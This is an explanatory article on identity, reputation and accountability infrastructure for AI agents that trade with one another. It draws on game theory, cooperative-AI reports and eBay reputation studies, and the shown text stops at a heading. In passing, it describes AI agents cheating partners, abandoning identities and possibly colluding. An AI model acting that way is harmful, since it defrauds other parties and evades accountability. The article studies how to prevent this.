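# Reputation, identity and accountability infrastructure for cooperation among AI agents

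## What the infrastructure is for and the argument behind it

Reputation, identity and accountability infrastructure for AI agents consists of systems, many still only proposed, that let a party to a deal find out which agent it is dealing with, how that agent has behaved before and who is responsible for it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in an open environment, such as buying, negotiating or running software. Agents acting for different people and firms have begun to deal with one another, and in many of these dealings each side can gain by cheating, but both lose if both cheat. The infrastructure is meant to make an agent's past conduct affect its later dealings, so that it gains by cooperating.

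### A swap between two purchasing agents

Suppose two manufacturers each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. One has surplus memory chips and needs connectors, and the other has surplus connectors and needs chips. The agents find each other online and agree to swap a lot of chips for a lot of connectors, with both lots shipping tonight. Nothing stops either agent from accepting the other's lot without sending its own.

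To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a surplus lot is worth 1 to the firm that owns it and 2 to the firm that needs it. If both agents ship, each firm ends up with 2. If neither ships, each firm keeps its own lot, worth 1. If only one ships, its firm ends up with 0 and the other firm has both lots, worth 3. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first firm's payoff.

| | Second agent ships | Second agent keeps its lot |
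|---|---|---|
| First agent ships | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent keeps its lot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Here, shipping is cooperation and keeping the lot is defection. The same four pairs of payoffs appear in the test prompts of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents.

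In game theory, the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. If both agents ship, either firm would gain 1 if its agent kept the lot instead. If only one ships, the cheated firm would have done better if its agent had kept its lot too. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both agents keep their lots and the two firms together hold 2 instead of the 4 they could have held.

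*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the players in this game already know everything about it, so better understanding or communication changes nothing. Whatever assurance the second agent sends, the first firm still earns 1 more by keeping the chips. Language models also do badly in related games when nothing is added to the rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GovSim, a 2024 test in which fifteen models managed shared resources such as a fishery, even the most advanced models of the time kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

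### Why a well-trained agent is not enough

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Each manufacturer is the principal of its own agent and can choose the agent's model, write its instructions, test it and train it further. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures system-level interventions. They do not change the agent on the other side of the deal.

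In the swap, an agent perfectly trained to serve the first firm's interest would keep the chips, since keeping pays more whatever the other agent does. An agent trained always to ship would earn 2 from an honest partner and 0 from a dishonest one. So the firm can have a loyal agent that defects or an honest one that strangers can exploit, even if its training works perfectly. Hammond and colleagues, who define alignment as getting an AI system to act on its principal's values and preferences, make the point more generally. They write that capable and aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together, even when their objectives are very similar. Dafoe and colleagues had made the same distinction five years earlier. They called the relation between a person and that person's machine a "vertical" coordination problem, and the relation between two or more principals a "horizontal"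 one, which remains even when the vertical problem is solved.

Developers could also train cooperation into the model itself, so that every copy ships with it. Where a few developers supply the models behind most agents, this might cover a large share of dealings between agents. Hammond and colleagues list cooperative dispositions among the directions worth pursuing, but they add that nobody can count on adjusting the objectives of every agent. Chan and colleagues note that many users may modify and deploy their own agents, which would limit what certifying developers can achieve.

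Knowing which model an agent runs on may be a weak guide to how it will behave, even if the model is unmodified. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put several frontier models in a simulated economy where an agent completes tasks to pay for its own upkeep. They report that reframing the task, or suggesting a different role to the agent, can change its behaviour dramatically. If that holds outside the simulation, the first manufacturer learns little about its connectors from knowing which model the other agent runs on.

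For this reason, much of the discussion concerns agent instances rather than models. An agent instance is one running copy of a model with its own user, memory, tools and interaction history. Chan and colleagues compare it to a running program, which an operating system gives its own process number. The two manufacturers may well rent the same model from the same company, but their instances serve different principals under different instructions, and only one of them may deserve trust.

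### Infrastructure outside the agent

Firms that cannot train a stranger's agent can still change the conditions under which it deals with others. Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. These environments include other agents, people, and existing institutions such as courts and markets.

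They compare the two approaches to measures for road traffic. Driver training corresponds to system-level intervention. Traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure because they affect every driver, regardless of who trained them. The two kinds of measure usually complement each other.

Chan and colleagues give agent infrastructure three functions. The first is attribution, which connects actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or some other party. In the swap, attribution would let the first firm confirm that the agent offering connectors acts for the second manufacturer. They call linking an agent to an authenticated legal identity in this way "identity binding". The second function is interaction, which shapes the exchange while it is under way. In escrow, for example, a third party holds both lots until both have arrived. Shared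 communication protocols also serve this function, as do oversight layers that let a manager stop an agent's action. The third is response, which covers detecting and remedying harm. For example, the cheated firm could file an incident report, or a rollback mechanism could void the transfer.

These functions depend heavily on one another, as a speed camera illustrates. Its photograph is useful only if the car has a number plate and a registry links that plate to an owner who must pay the fine. Chan and colleagues use plates and registries as their analogy for identity binding.

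The parts also differ in how many users they need. A single firm can benefit immediately from putting an oversight layer on its own agents, whereas an agent's ID helps only if other parties recognise it. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build communication protocols, which make agents more useful and so earn money, but to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting. That matters especially for reputation systems, which depend on reports of past conduct.

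Chan and colleagues do not list reputation separately in their catalogue, but they raise it in an open question about whether IDs need an accompanying registry or reviewing system. The case for reputation comes from older work on cooperation between machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set out a research programme before language-model agents were widely used, names understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as four things that help parties cooperate. Reputation falls under the last two. It is an institution in the way that eBay and Amazon ratings are, and it works as a commitment because anyone with a good reputation risks losing it by behaving badly, even in a brief encounter.

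*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, brought the idea to language-model agents. It divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict (which includes social dilemmas) and collusion, and lists seven factors that contribute to them. It discusses identifiers under one of these factors, commitment and trust. People and other agents will by default have little trust in agents that their owners run remotely and can easily create or delete. Unique identifiers would allow reputation systems to form, but those systems would need some monitoring of what agents do, which would raise privacy problems.

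*Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes one possible division of labour. A central body such as a government issues the IDs, and the agents handle enforcement by refusing to deal with anyone who has no verifiable ID or has a history of bad behaviour.

### Identifier, log, reputation, commitment

Discussions of this subject easily confuse four notions, and the differences matter because a system may provide only one or two of the four.

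An identifier is a label that picks out one agent, instance or account across interactions. If the second manufacturer's agent carries the label 4471 and nobody can forge it, the first firm can use the label to recognize 4471 when they meet again, but not to learn how it has behaved.

An activity log records what an agent did so that someone can check it later. The log might show that agent 4471 accepted the chips at nine in the evening and never booked a courier for the connectors. A reader has to judge whether that was fraud or a failed booking, and the log won't deter anyone if nobody reads it.

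Reputation is what later partners believe about an agent based on reports of its past conduct, often condensed into a score. It needs an identifier to attach to, but it does not need a log. Most ratings in everyday commerce rest on the word of customers, who may be mistaken or may lie. An agent also gains no reputation from a complete and accurate log that stays on a private server. The log and the reputation coincide in the artificial setting of *CoopEval*, where the prompt in the reputation condition shows an agent the past moves of its next partner and some past moves of the agents that partner had met.

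A commitment concerns future behavior. Hammond and colleagues say that a party commits itself when it binds itself to a course of action so that backing out becomes impossible or costly, and that the commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. Escrow can make a commitment credible even between strangers who have no record to check and will never meet again. Dafoe and colleagues apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating, because its only options are now a payoff of 2 for shipping or 1 for keeping. Commitment devices can also do harm, because they can make threats credible as well as promises.

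Reputation overlaps with commitment devices when it serves as collateral, but it binds an agent only loosely. Unlike escrow, which holds the actual assets, reputation puts only future trade at stake, and the agent may decide at any moment that this trade is worth less than what it would gain by breaking the agreement.

### Five premises

None of these works sets out the whole argument for how identifiers and records lead to cooperation, but it can be pieced together from them roughly as follows. Agents repeatedly make deals like the swap, mostly with different partners. An agent that keeps its lot gains 1 tonight, but the infrastructure makes it lose more than 1 in later business, so an agent that serves its principal's interest ships. This conclusion depends on five premises.

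1. Cooperation pays when the future matters and defection is answered. Later deals must be worth enough to the second manufacturer, and later partners must treat a cheat worse than they treat an honest trader.
2. Later partners can learn of past conduct. The firm that lost its chips knows what happened; the next firm has to know it too, before it ships anything.
3. The record attaches to an identity that its holder cannot cheaply drop or multiply. Otherwise 4471 comes back next week as 4472, or arrives with fifty invented customers to vouch for it.
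4. The record is true. Bad conduct has to enter it, and a rival's false complaint has to stay out.
5. The loss falls on someone whose choices respond to it. That may be the agent, the firm behind it, or whoever writes its instructions, but there has to be somebody.

The fifth premise is usually obvious for human traders, because the person who cheats is the one who later loses customers, but it needs to be stated for software agents. Perrault and Wilder note that an agent may have no unique future continuation, and that cooperation through repeated dealings could be harder to establish if agents don't care about the reputation of their continuations. An instance that shuts down after a swap has no future business to lose, but its firm does if the record can be traced to the firm.

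*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets, combines the third and fifth premises. It examines when reputation alone can discipline an agent whose visible identity has no lasting tie to an accountable principal, so that whoever controls the agent can abandon that identity and create another. On the engineering side, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) surveys existing work on verifiable records and finds that there is still no systematic way to bind the responsible user, the agent's code and a point of accountability.

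If all five premises hold, cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the longer game, but agents may not reach it. Dafoe and colleagues think that moving a group to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than keeping it there, because the parties have not yet learned from experience that cooperation will benefit them.

Commitment devices need fewer of the premises. An escrow service that holds both lots does not need the first three, because it does not rely on the future or the past. It still needs a true report that the box arrived and contained connectors. A deposit that a cheat forfeits also needs the fifth premise, because the forfeit deters cheating only if the money belonged to someone who would mind losing it.

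## How repeated games and reputation make cooperation pay

Game theorists have for decades studied the first two premises, that cooperation pays when later dealings matter and that later partners can find out what an agent did. Their simplest case is two firms that trade with each other repeatedly.

### The same two firms every week

Suppose the two manufacturers' agents arrange the same swap every week. They are now playing a repeated game, and the outcome depends on how much next week's payoff matters compared with tonight's. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A δ of 0.9 can mean that a payoff of 1 next week is worth 0.9 now, or that there is a 90% chance of another week. *CoopEval* uses the second meaning, and a biased coin toss after each round decides whether the game continues.

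Suppose both agents follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Each agent ships its lot as long as both have always shipped, but once either keeps its lot, both keep theirs for ever.

- An agent that always ships earns 2 every week, which adds up to 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).
- An agent that keeps its lot tonight earns 3 now and 1 in every later week, which adds up to 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
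- Shipping is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

The threat is credible because, once each agent expects the other to keep its lot, neither gains by shipping. Cheating gains 1 tonight and loses 1 in every later week. At the threshold, δ = 1/2, the firms can expect one more week on average, so the expected loss equals the gain.

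*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this field, gives the general condition that the gain from cheating once must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round. The threshold for δ therefore depends on the size of the deal. If cheating on an unusually large order would gain 9, and later swaps stay at their usual size, δ has to be at least 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.8 would ship in a hundred ordinary swaps and then cheat on the large order.

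Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of a much broader result, the folk theorem. The theorem covers any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than it can secure when the others do their worst. Under a mild technical condition, some equilibrium produces those payoffs if the players are patient enough and see everything the others do. In the swap, a firm can always secure 1 by keeping its lot. Patient firms can therefore sustain 2 each in equilibrium, but they can also sustain a lopsided deal in which the first firm ships every week and the second skips every third week. The first then averages 1.33 and the second 2.33, and the first accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. Competing sellers can keep prices high in the same way.

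All this depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. Suppose both agents know that they'll trade for exactly ten weeks. In week ten there is no later business to lose, so both keep their lots. Both can foresee this in week nine, so nothing they do then will affect week ten, and they keep their lots in week nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of gossip among language-model agents, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a public record of everyone's conduct doesn't change this result. When the number of rounds is finite and known, defecting every time is still the only equilibrium in which each agent acts in its own interest at every stage. The problem therefore arises in a fixed series of deliveries but not in an open-ended supply relationship.

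### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each program also played a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Fourteen people entered the first tournament, in which each game lasted 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The second tournament drew 62 entries from people who had seen the earlier result and didn't know when a game would end. Tit-for-tat won again. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) drew on these results to argue that reciprocity can get started where nobody cooperates, do well among many other strategies and resist invasion once established.

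Tit-for-tat won the tournaments on total points, which depended on which other programs had entered, so its wins don't prove that it is the best strategy. In a field of programs that always cooperate, it would have scored less than a program that always defects. It can't beat its partner in a single game, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It also copes badly with accidents. If a courier loses a box that one tit-for-tat agent shipped to another, the two take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them. Each program also faced the same partner throughout a game, so it could retaliate directly against a partner that defected.

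### When the cheat can move on

Many agents will deal with one stranger after another. Suppose either agent can leave its partner after any swap and find a new one who knows nothing about its past. If new partners trusted each other at once, an agent could cheat, leave and cheat again, earning 3 each time.

Wolitzky describes a remedy that needs no records. New partners wait before they start shipping their lots, so an agent that cheats and leaves must wait again with its next partner. For the swap, one week of waiting is too short, because a cheater gains 1 tonight and later loses only δ, which is less than 1. With two weeks it loses δ + δ², which is at least 1 when δ is about 0.62 or higher. The remedy suits suppliers who may stay together for years, but not agents that will meet only once, because they have no waiting period to get through.

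Changing partners need not make cooperation harder to sustain if everyone knows what everyone else has done. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, study a rule under which a cheat's next partner punishes the cheat, even though that partner lost nothing. An agent ships its lot unless its new partner broke the rule in the partner's last deal and the agent did not break it in its own. However the traders meet, the rule is an equilibrium if δ is high enough, and with the swap's payoffs the threshold is again 1/2. In another case they consider, traders never meet twice and their conduct can't influence any future partner, even indirectly, so everyone cheats at every opportunity.

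Communities without any records fall between these cases, since news of a cheat can still spread through the cheating it provokes. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which agents sustain cooperation although each knows only its own experience. Every agent ships until someone cheats it, then stops shipping to anyone. The victim of a single cheat therefore defects on its next partner, who defects on others, until nobody ships to anyone, including the original cheat. The number of defecting agents can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,000 this takes at least about ten rounds, and meanwhile the cheat keeps finding honest partners. Agents in larger communities must therefore be more patient for cooperation to last, though Wolitzky shows that the patience required grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

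The scheme is fragile because one lost box can start the same breakdown in cooperation as one fraud. Glenn Ellison's 1994 work, as Wolitzky summarises it, offers a partial fix in which the community starts afresh from time to time, when a random signal appears that everyone can see. Each breakdown then ends, and occasional accidents do little harm. But the fix applies to a community of fixed size in which accidents are rare and unconnected, and Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable.

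A few agents that never cooperate do much more damage than accidental defections. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that such agents can make cooperation impossible in large anonymous groups. In the version that Wolitzky's survey presents, each agent has a small fixed chance of being a permanent defector. In a big enough group, the others can hardly tell whether there are forty permanent defectors or forty-one. An ordinary agent that starts defecting every time therefore changes almost nothing about how the others behave, so it has no reason to cooperate. This holds however patient the agents are. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that communities could split into smaller groups, though they would lose some gains from trade.

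Visible identities let agents remember who cheated them, but Sugaya and Wolitzky find that they help little when the group is large relative to its members' patience. Wolitzky's explanation is that each agent gets too little information per round. An agent sees one action by one partner per round, so keeping track of 10,000 others takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. With δ = 0.99, an agent gives weight to roughly the next hundred deals, so a punishment thousands of rounds away won't deter it.

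If partners can tell each other before a deal what they think of everyone else, cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. This is the theoretical reason for pairing an identifier with shared records.

### A score that strangers can check

Indirect reciprocity means cooperating with those who are known to have cooperated with others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple model of it in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). In their model, one party can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b. The swap is two such gifts at once, because each firm gives up a lot worth 1 to itself and 2 to the other. Under image scoring, an agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the other party was. Others then help agents with good scores and refuse those with bad ones.

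Such a score can work even if partners often fail to see it. Let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's record, and suppose that agents help anyone they don't know to be bad. An agent that always helps earns b − c per round, while one that never helps earns an average of (1 − q)b, because only partners who don't know its record help it. Helping earns more if b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b. If helping costs 1 and brings the other side 4, partners must know the record more than 25% of the time. In the swap, where the benefit is 2, they must know it more than half the time.

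This comparison leaves out the discount factor, δ. Zhu and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which everyone sees every action but the future may count for less. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if δ is at least c/b.

The two conditions combine into one if we assume that a single refusal marks an agent permanently and that refusing a marked agent doesn't harm one's own record. An agent that stops helping saves c in every round, starting now, but loses b with probability q in each round after this one. Helping is the better choice if δ × q ≥ c/b. In the swap, an agent with δ = 0.8 does better by helping only if its partners know its record at least 62.5% of the time. If they know it less than half the time, helping is never the better choice, however patient the agent is. A registry that few agents consult may therefore fail to sustain cooperation even among traders who care a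 lot about future business.

### Punishing a cheat without looking like one

Image scoring can discourage agents from punishing cheats. Suppose agent 4471 has cheated, and its next partner, agent 5120, knows this. To deter cheating, 5120 should keep its lot. But doing so lowers 5120's own score, and 5120's next partner will see only that it failed to ship. 5120 may therefore do better to ship to the cheat, and if every agent reasons this way, cheating goes unpunished. An agent that cooperates with everyone, including known cheats, is a second-order free rider, because it benefits when others deter cheating but does none of the punishing itself.

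Wolitzky's survey describes the problem more exactly. Suppose that shipping a lot improves an agent's record enough to gain it R in later business. If the record shows only the agent's own actions, R doesn't depend on who the partner was. 5120 will ship to an honest partner only if R is at least 1, because keeping the lot would gain it 1. With a cheat, who will keep his own lot, 5120 will do the same only if R is at most 1, because shipping would lose it 1. Both conditions hold in the swap only if R is exactly 1, which leaves the agent indifferent between shipping and keeping in both cases. A market that relied on this would be fragile, because any small disturbance would end the indifference.

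In other social dilemmas, the gain from cheating an honest partner differs from the loss from shipping to a cheat. If the gain is larger, no value of R works, and Wolitzky reports that universal defection is then the only equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers what it does. If the gain is sufficiently smaller than the loss, records of an agent's own conduct can support cooperation robustly, as Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*.

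Agents can also punish by declining to trade. Suppose that when either side walks away, both do better than under mutual defection but worse than under an honest trade. An agent that expects its partner to ship would rather trade than walk away, so others won't mistake walking away for exploitation. Wolitzky reports that simple records then support cooperation much more reliably. This may be the easiest fix for a designer of agent markets, since it only requires the record to distinguish a declined deal from a broken one.

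The better-known fix also uses the partner's record. Under a standing norm, an agent loses good standing if it refuses a partner in good standing, but not if it refuses one in bad standing. Agent 5120 can then punish 4471 without losing its own good standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms of this kind in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). They let the judgement of an action depend on whether the actor helped and on whether the actor and the recipient each had a good or bad reputation. This gives eight situations and 256 possible ways of judging them, which combine with 16 possible rules for when to help to make 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation high and resist defectors even when agents make occasional mistakes. Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing a good recipient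 earns a bad one, and a good agent stays good when it refuses a bad recipient. They differ only in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps another bad one, and a bad agent that refuses another bad one. Each of these three actions can be judged good or bad, which gives the eight norms.

The table compares the judgements for an agent that starts in good standing.

| What the agent does | Image scoring | Standing | Leading eight |
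|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Keeps its lot from a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Keeps its lot from a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |
| Ships to a bad partner | Good | Good | Good under four norms, bad under four |

The third row removes the penalty for punishing. The last row matters for second-order free riders because shipping to a known cheat is itself an offence under four of the norms.

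### How much a record has to contain

A registry need not store the partner's whole reputation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, find that records of both parties' actions support more outcomes than records of an agent's own actions alone. Applied to the swap, Wolitzky's simple construction counts an agent's record as good if, in every past deal, either both sides shipped or both kept their lots. Two agents with good records ship, and all other pairs keep their lots. An agent that punishes a cheat by keeping its lot still has a good record, because the cheat keeps its lot too, but an agent that ships to a cheat loses its good record.

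Under this construction, an honest agent that ships to a cheat with a good record loses its own good record too, because only one side shipped. This never happens in the idealised model, where nobody cheats. A real market would punish victims along with offenders unless its records were detailed enough to tell them apart.

Detailed records kept for a limited time can also undermine cooperation. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) in which lenders see what each borrower did in the last few periods. A borrower whose only default is about to drop out of the record is nearly as safe as one with a clean history, so lenders lend to him. The oldest visible period therefore doesn't deter default, and the record is in effect one period shorter. The same reasoning then applies to the shorter record, and so on until lending collapses. Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether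 a borrower defaulted at any time in that window, because they can't single out the borrower whose default is about to expire.

Norms that take the partner's reputation into account also require agents to agree about reputations. Suppose agent 4471 is honest, but agent 5120 has wrongly concluded that it cheated. When they meet, 5120 keeps its lot, as the norm requires. A third agent that knows 4471 is honest sees 5120 exploiting a good partner and marks 5120 as bad. When this third agent later refuses 5120, anyone who still thinks well of 5120 will lower the third agent's reputation. One mistaken judgment has now damaged the reputations of two agents, although both followed the norm.

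Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that most of the leading eight norms stop being stable once agents form their opinions privately and sometimes misperceive what happened. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) similarly write that image scoring fails to give robust incentives, and that models based on standing are not robust in the information they need.

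A shared registry removes the disagreement, because everyone reads the same entry. The entry may still be wrong, but agents at least use the same record to interpret later conduct. Zhu and colleagues object that the classic norms often assume such central monitoring, which decentralised agents may not have. *CoopEval* notes that researchers have not agreed on how much context a reputation should include, and that simple rules based on a partner's own past actions seem to explain human behaviour better than more elaborate ones.

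### One record-keeper instead of universal knowledge

We have assumed so far that each cheated agent tells the rest of the market and that each later partner checks for such reports. Both steps take effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. Milgrom and colleagues built a model in which a single record-keeper gives traders a selfish reason to do both. They drew on the "law merchant", the commercial law that private judges are said to have applied in medieval Europe, and on the fairs of Champagne, where a judge could do little to a merchant who had left for home.

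In the model, no two traders meet twice, and a trader knows only his own past deals. Each deal has six steps.

1. Before trading, either party may pay a fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A party may then pay to bring a complaint, but only if it made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, whom the basic model assumes to be honest and infallible, awards damages if an honest trader was cheated.
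5. The cheat decides whether to pay, since nobody can force him.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid judgment.

A trader with no unpaid judgments checks whether their partner has any. The two deal honestly if both have checked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. A trader who cheats and doesn't pay the resulting judgment therefore never makes another profitable deal.

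Compared with not trading at all, an honest swap earns each firm 1, and cheating successfully earns a firm 2. Paying the damages must cost the cheating firm at least 1, or it would cheat and pay up. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the victim would not complain to the judge. But they can't cost the cheating firm more than its future business is worth, or it would refuse to pay. When an enquiry costs 0.1 and complaining costs little, all these conditions can hold if δ is at least 0.53, only slightly above the 0.50 that was enough when everyone knew everything for free. When an enquiry costs 0.5, δ must be at least two thirds.

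The rule in step 3 gives traders a reason to make enquiries. Checking a stranger's record mainly protects other people, by penalising past offences, so traders might otherwise leave it to someone else. But a trader who skips the check loses the right to complain, and his partner will cheat him. In equilibrium, nobody cheats and the judge never hears a case, so the only running cost is the fee. The arrangement can keep traders honest even when the temptation to cheat is severe. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest dealing, a complaint costs three times the profit on an honest deal, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Traders still deal honestly if δ is 0.9.

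A judge who can damage traders' reputations can also extort money from them. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader pays him. They find an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because each expects that paying once would lead to the same demand every time. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses his fee. This equilibrium requires more patience. For the swap with a fee of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.53 to about 0.68. They consider it harder to prevent a trader with an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. The victim and the public would both want that judgment disclosed, but neither is present when the bribe is paid.

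They also concede that their model covers a single trading centre and doesn't explain how news of dishonesty would reach another. The model's historical basis is also disputed. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that the familiar account of a medieval law merchant is a myth, and that merchants had little need of a specialised law. Her criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes the model weak evidence that such a system ever worked in practice.

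### Why everyone may still cheat

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these schemes. If an agent expects all others to keep their lots regardless of its record, a good record brings it no business, and it should keep its own lot too. Zhu and colleagues make this point about public gossip, which fails if agents ignore the messages or if the messages are untrue. The same can happen among the law merchant's traders, because a trader gains nothing by paying the fee if nobody else makes enquiries.

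The theory does little to explain how a group moves from one equilibrium to the other. The economists Bowles and Gintis call the lack of anyone to coordinate the players the "missing choreographer" problem. Wolitzky knows of no work on whether this problem gets worse in larger repeated games.

Whether cooperation is worth the risk in the weekly swap depends on what an agent expects its partner to do. Suppose the agent must choose between grim trigger and always keeping its lot, without knowing which of the two its partner has chosen. Compared with always keeping its lot, grim trigger loses the agent 1 if the partner always keeps its lot, and gains it (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) if the partner also plays grim trigger. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger is worth the risk only if at least two in three partners also play it, while at δ = 0.9 one in nine is enough.

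## What online marketplaces learned about reputation systems

The models above mostly rely on the fourth premise, that an agent's record is true. In real markets, the other party to a deal usually writes the record. Human marketplaces have the longest experience with such records, especially eBay, which introduced ratings in 1996.

On eBay the buyer normally pays first and waits for the parcel, so the seller has most of the chances to cheat. In the years the main studies cover, each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. The site showed the seller's score beside every listing, which was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively.

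### Sorting sellers and deterring cheats

Some sellers are careless or dishonest regardless of how they are rated, and a score like this can help buyers avoid them. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. A score can also deter cheating by sellers who could deliver but are tempted not to, a problem known as moral hazard. The repeated games discussed so far are mainly about deterrence.

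A seller's record can help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones and deter sellers from cheating, but it may do one well and the other badly. Telling sellers apart requires that past conduct predict future conduct, which would fail for an AI agent whose owner replaced its model or instructions. Deterrence fails with a trader who is about to retire, however good the record.

Laboratory experiments show that records of past behavior can change how people behave as well as reveal it. In a 2003 study by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship. Among strangers, buyers sent money and sellers shipped more often when past play was visible than when it was hidden, but they did so most often when the same two people kept meeting.

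### What an established record earns

The value of a reputation score is hard to measure from ordinary sales data, because sellers with high scores also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues avoided this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) by having one dealer sell under several names.

The dealer, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and co-wrote the paper. His usual account had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of lots that he judged equal in subject and value. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and he gave every buyer the same service.

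Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. After adjusting for the unsold lots, they estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to about 19% more, and the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Some of the premium may come from customers' own memories of Swanson. People who had rated him before the experiment did 24% of the bidding on lots from his usual account, compared with 11% on lots from the new accounts. Of the fifteen earlier studies of ordinary eBay sales that Resnick and colleagues review, most found that positive ratings helped sellers, but three found no such effect.

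A premium of this size could deter fraud if cheating once destroyed a seller's record. A seller who took the money for a $15 lot, kept the postcards and sold them again would then lose about $1.20 on each later lot, so he would lose more than he gained if he had at least thirteen more lots to sell. But one complaint barely lowers a score of 2,000. Resnick and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their experiment how many times a seller could cheat before ruining a strong record, or how many sales it takes to build one.

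### What a bad rating does

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of their own new accounts to leave one or two negative ratings on each. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs. The accounts without negative ratings sold 16 lots and those with them sold 14, and there was no apparent price penalty either.

Buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by sellers with a clean record drew a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for sellers with one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked past the score beside the listing, which one complaint barely changed. The sample was small, though, and buyers may have distrusted complaints that gave no details and came from accounts with no history.

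Sellers' histories over longer periods show a much larger effect. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that a typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, or about 72 after four weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but reduced sales much less.

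An earlier version of the paper, by Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), offers a model that could explain why complaints arrive faster after the first one. In the model, sellers make less effort once their reputation has fallen, which leads to more complaints. This is a weakness of reputation as a deterrent, since sellers have the most reason to behave well while their record is still clean. Another possible explanation is that buyers complain more readily once someone else has.

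Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. This fits sellers who had decided to leave and stopped caring, although a run of bad luck could also have driven them out. Some may have come back under new names.

### Retaliation

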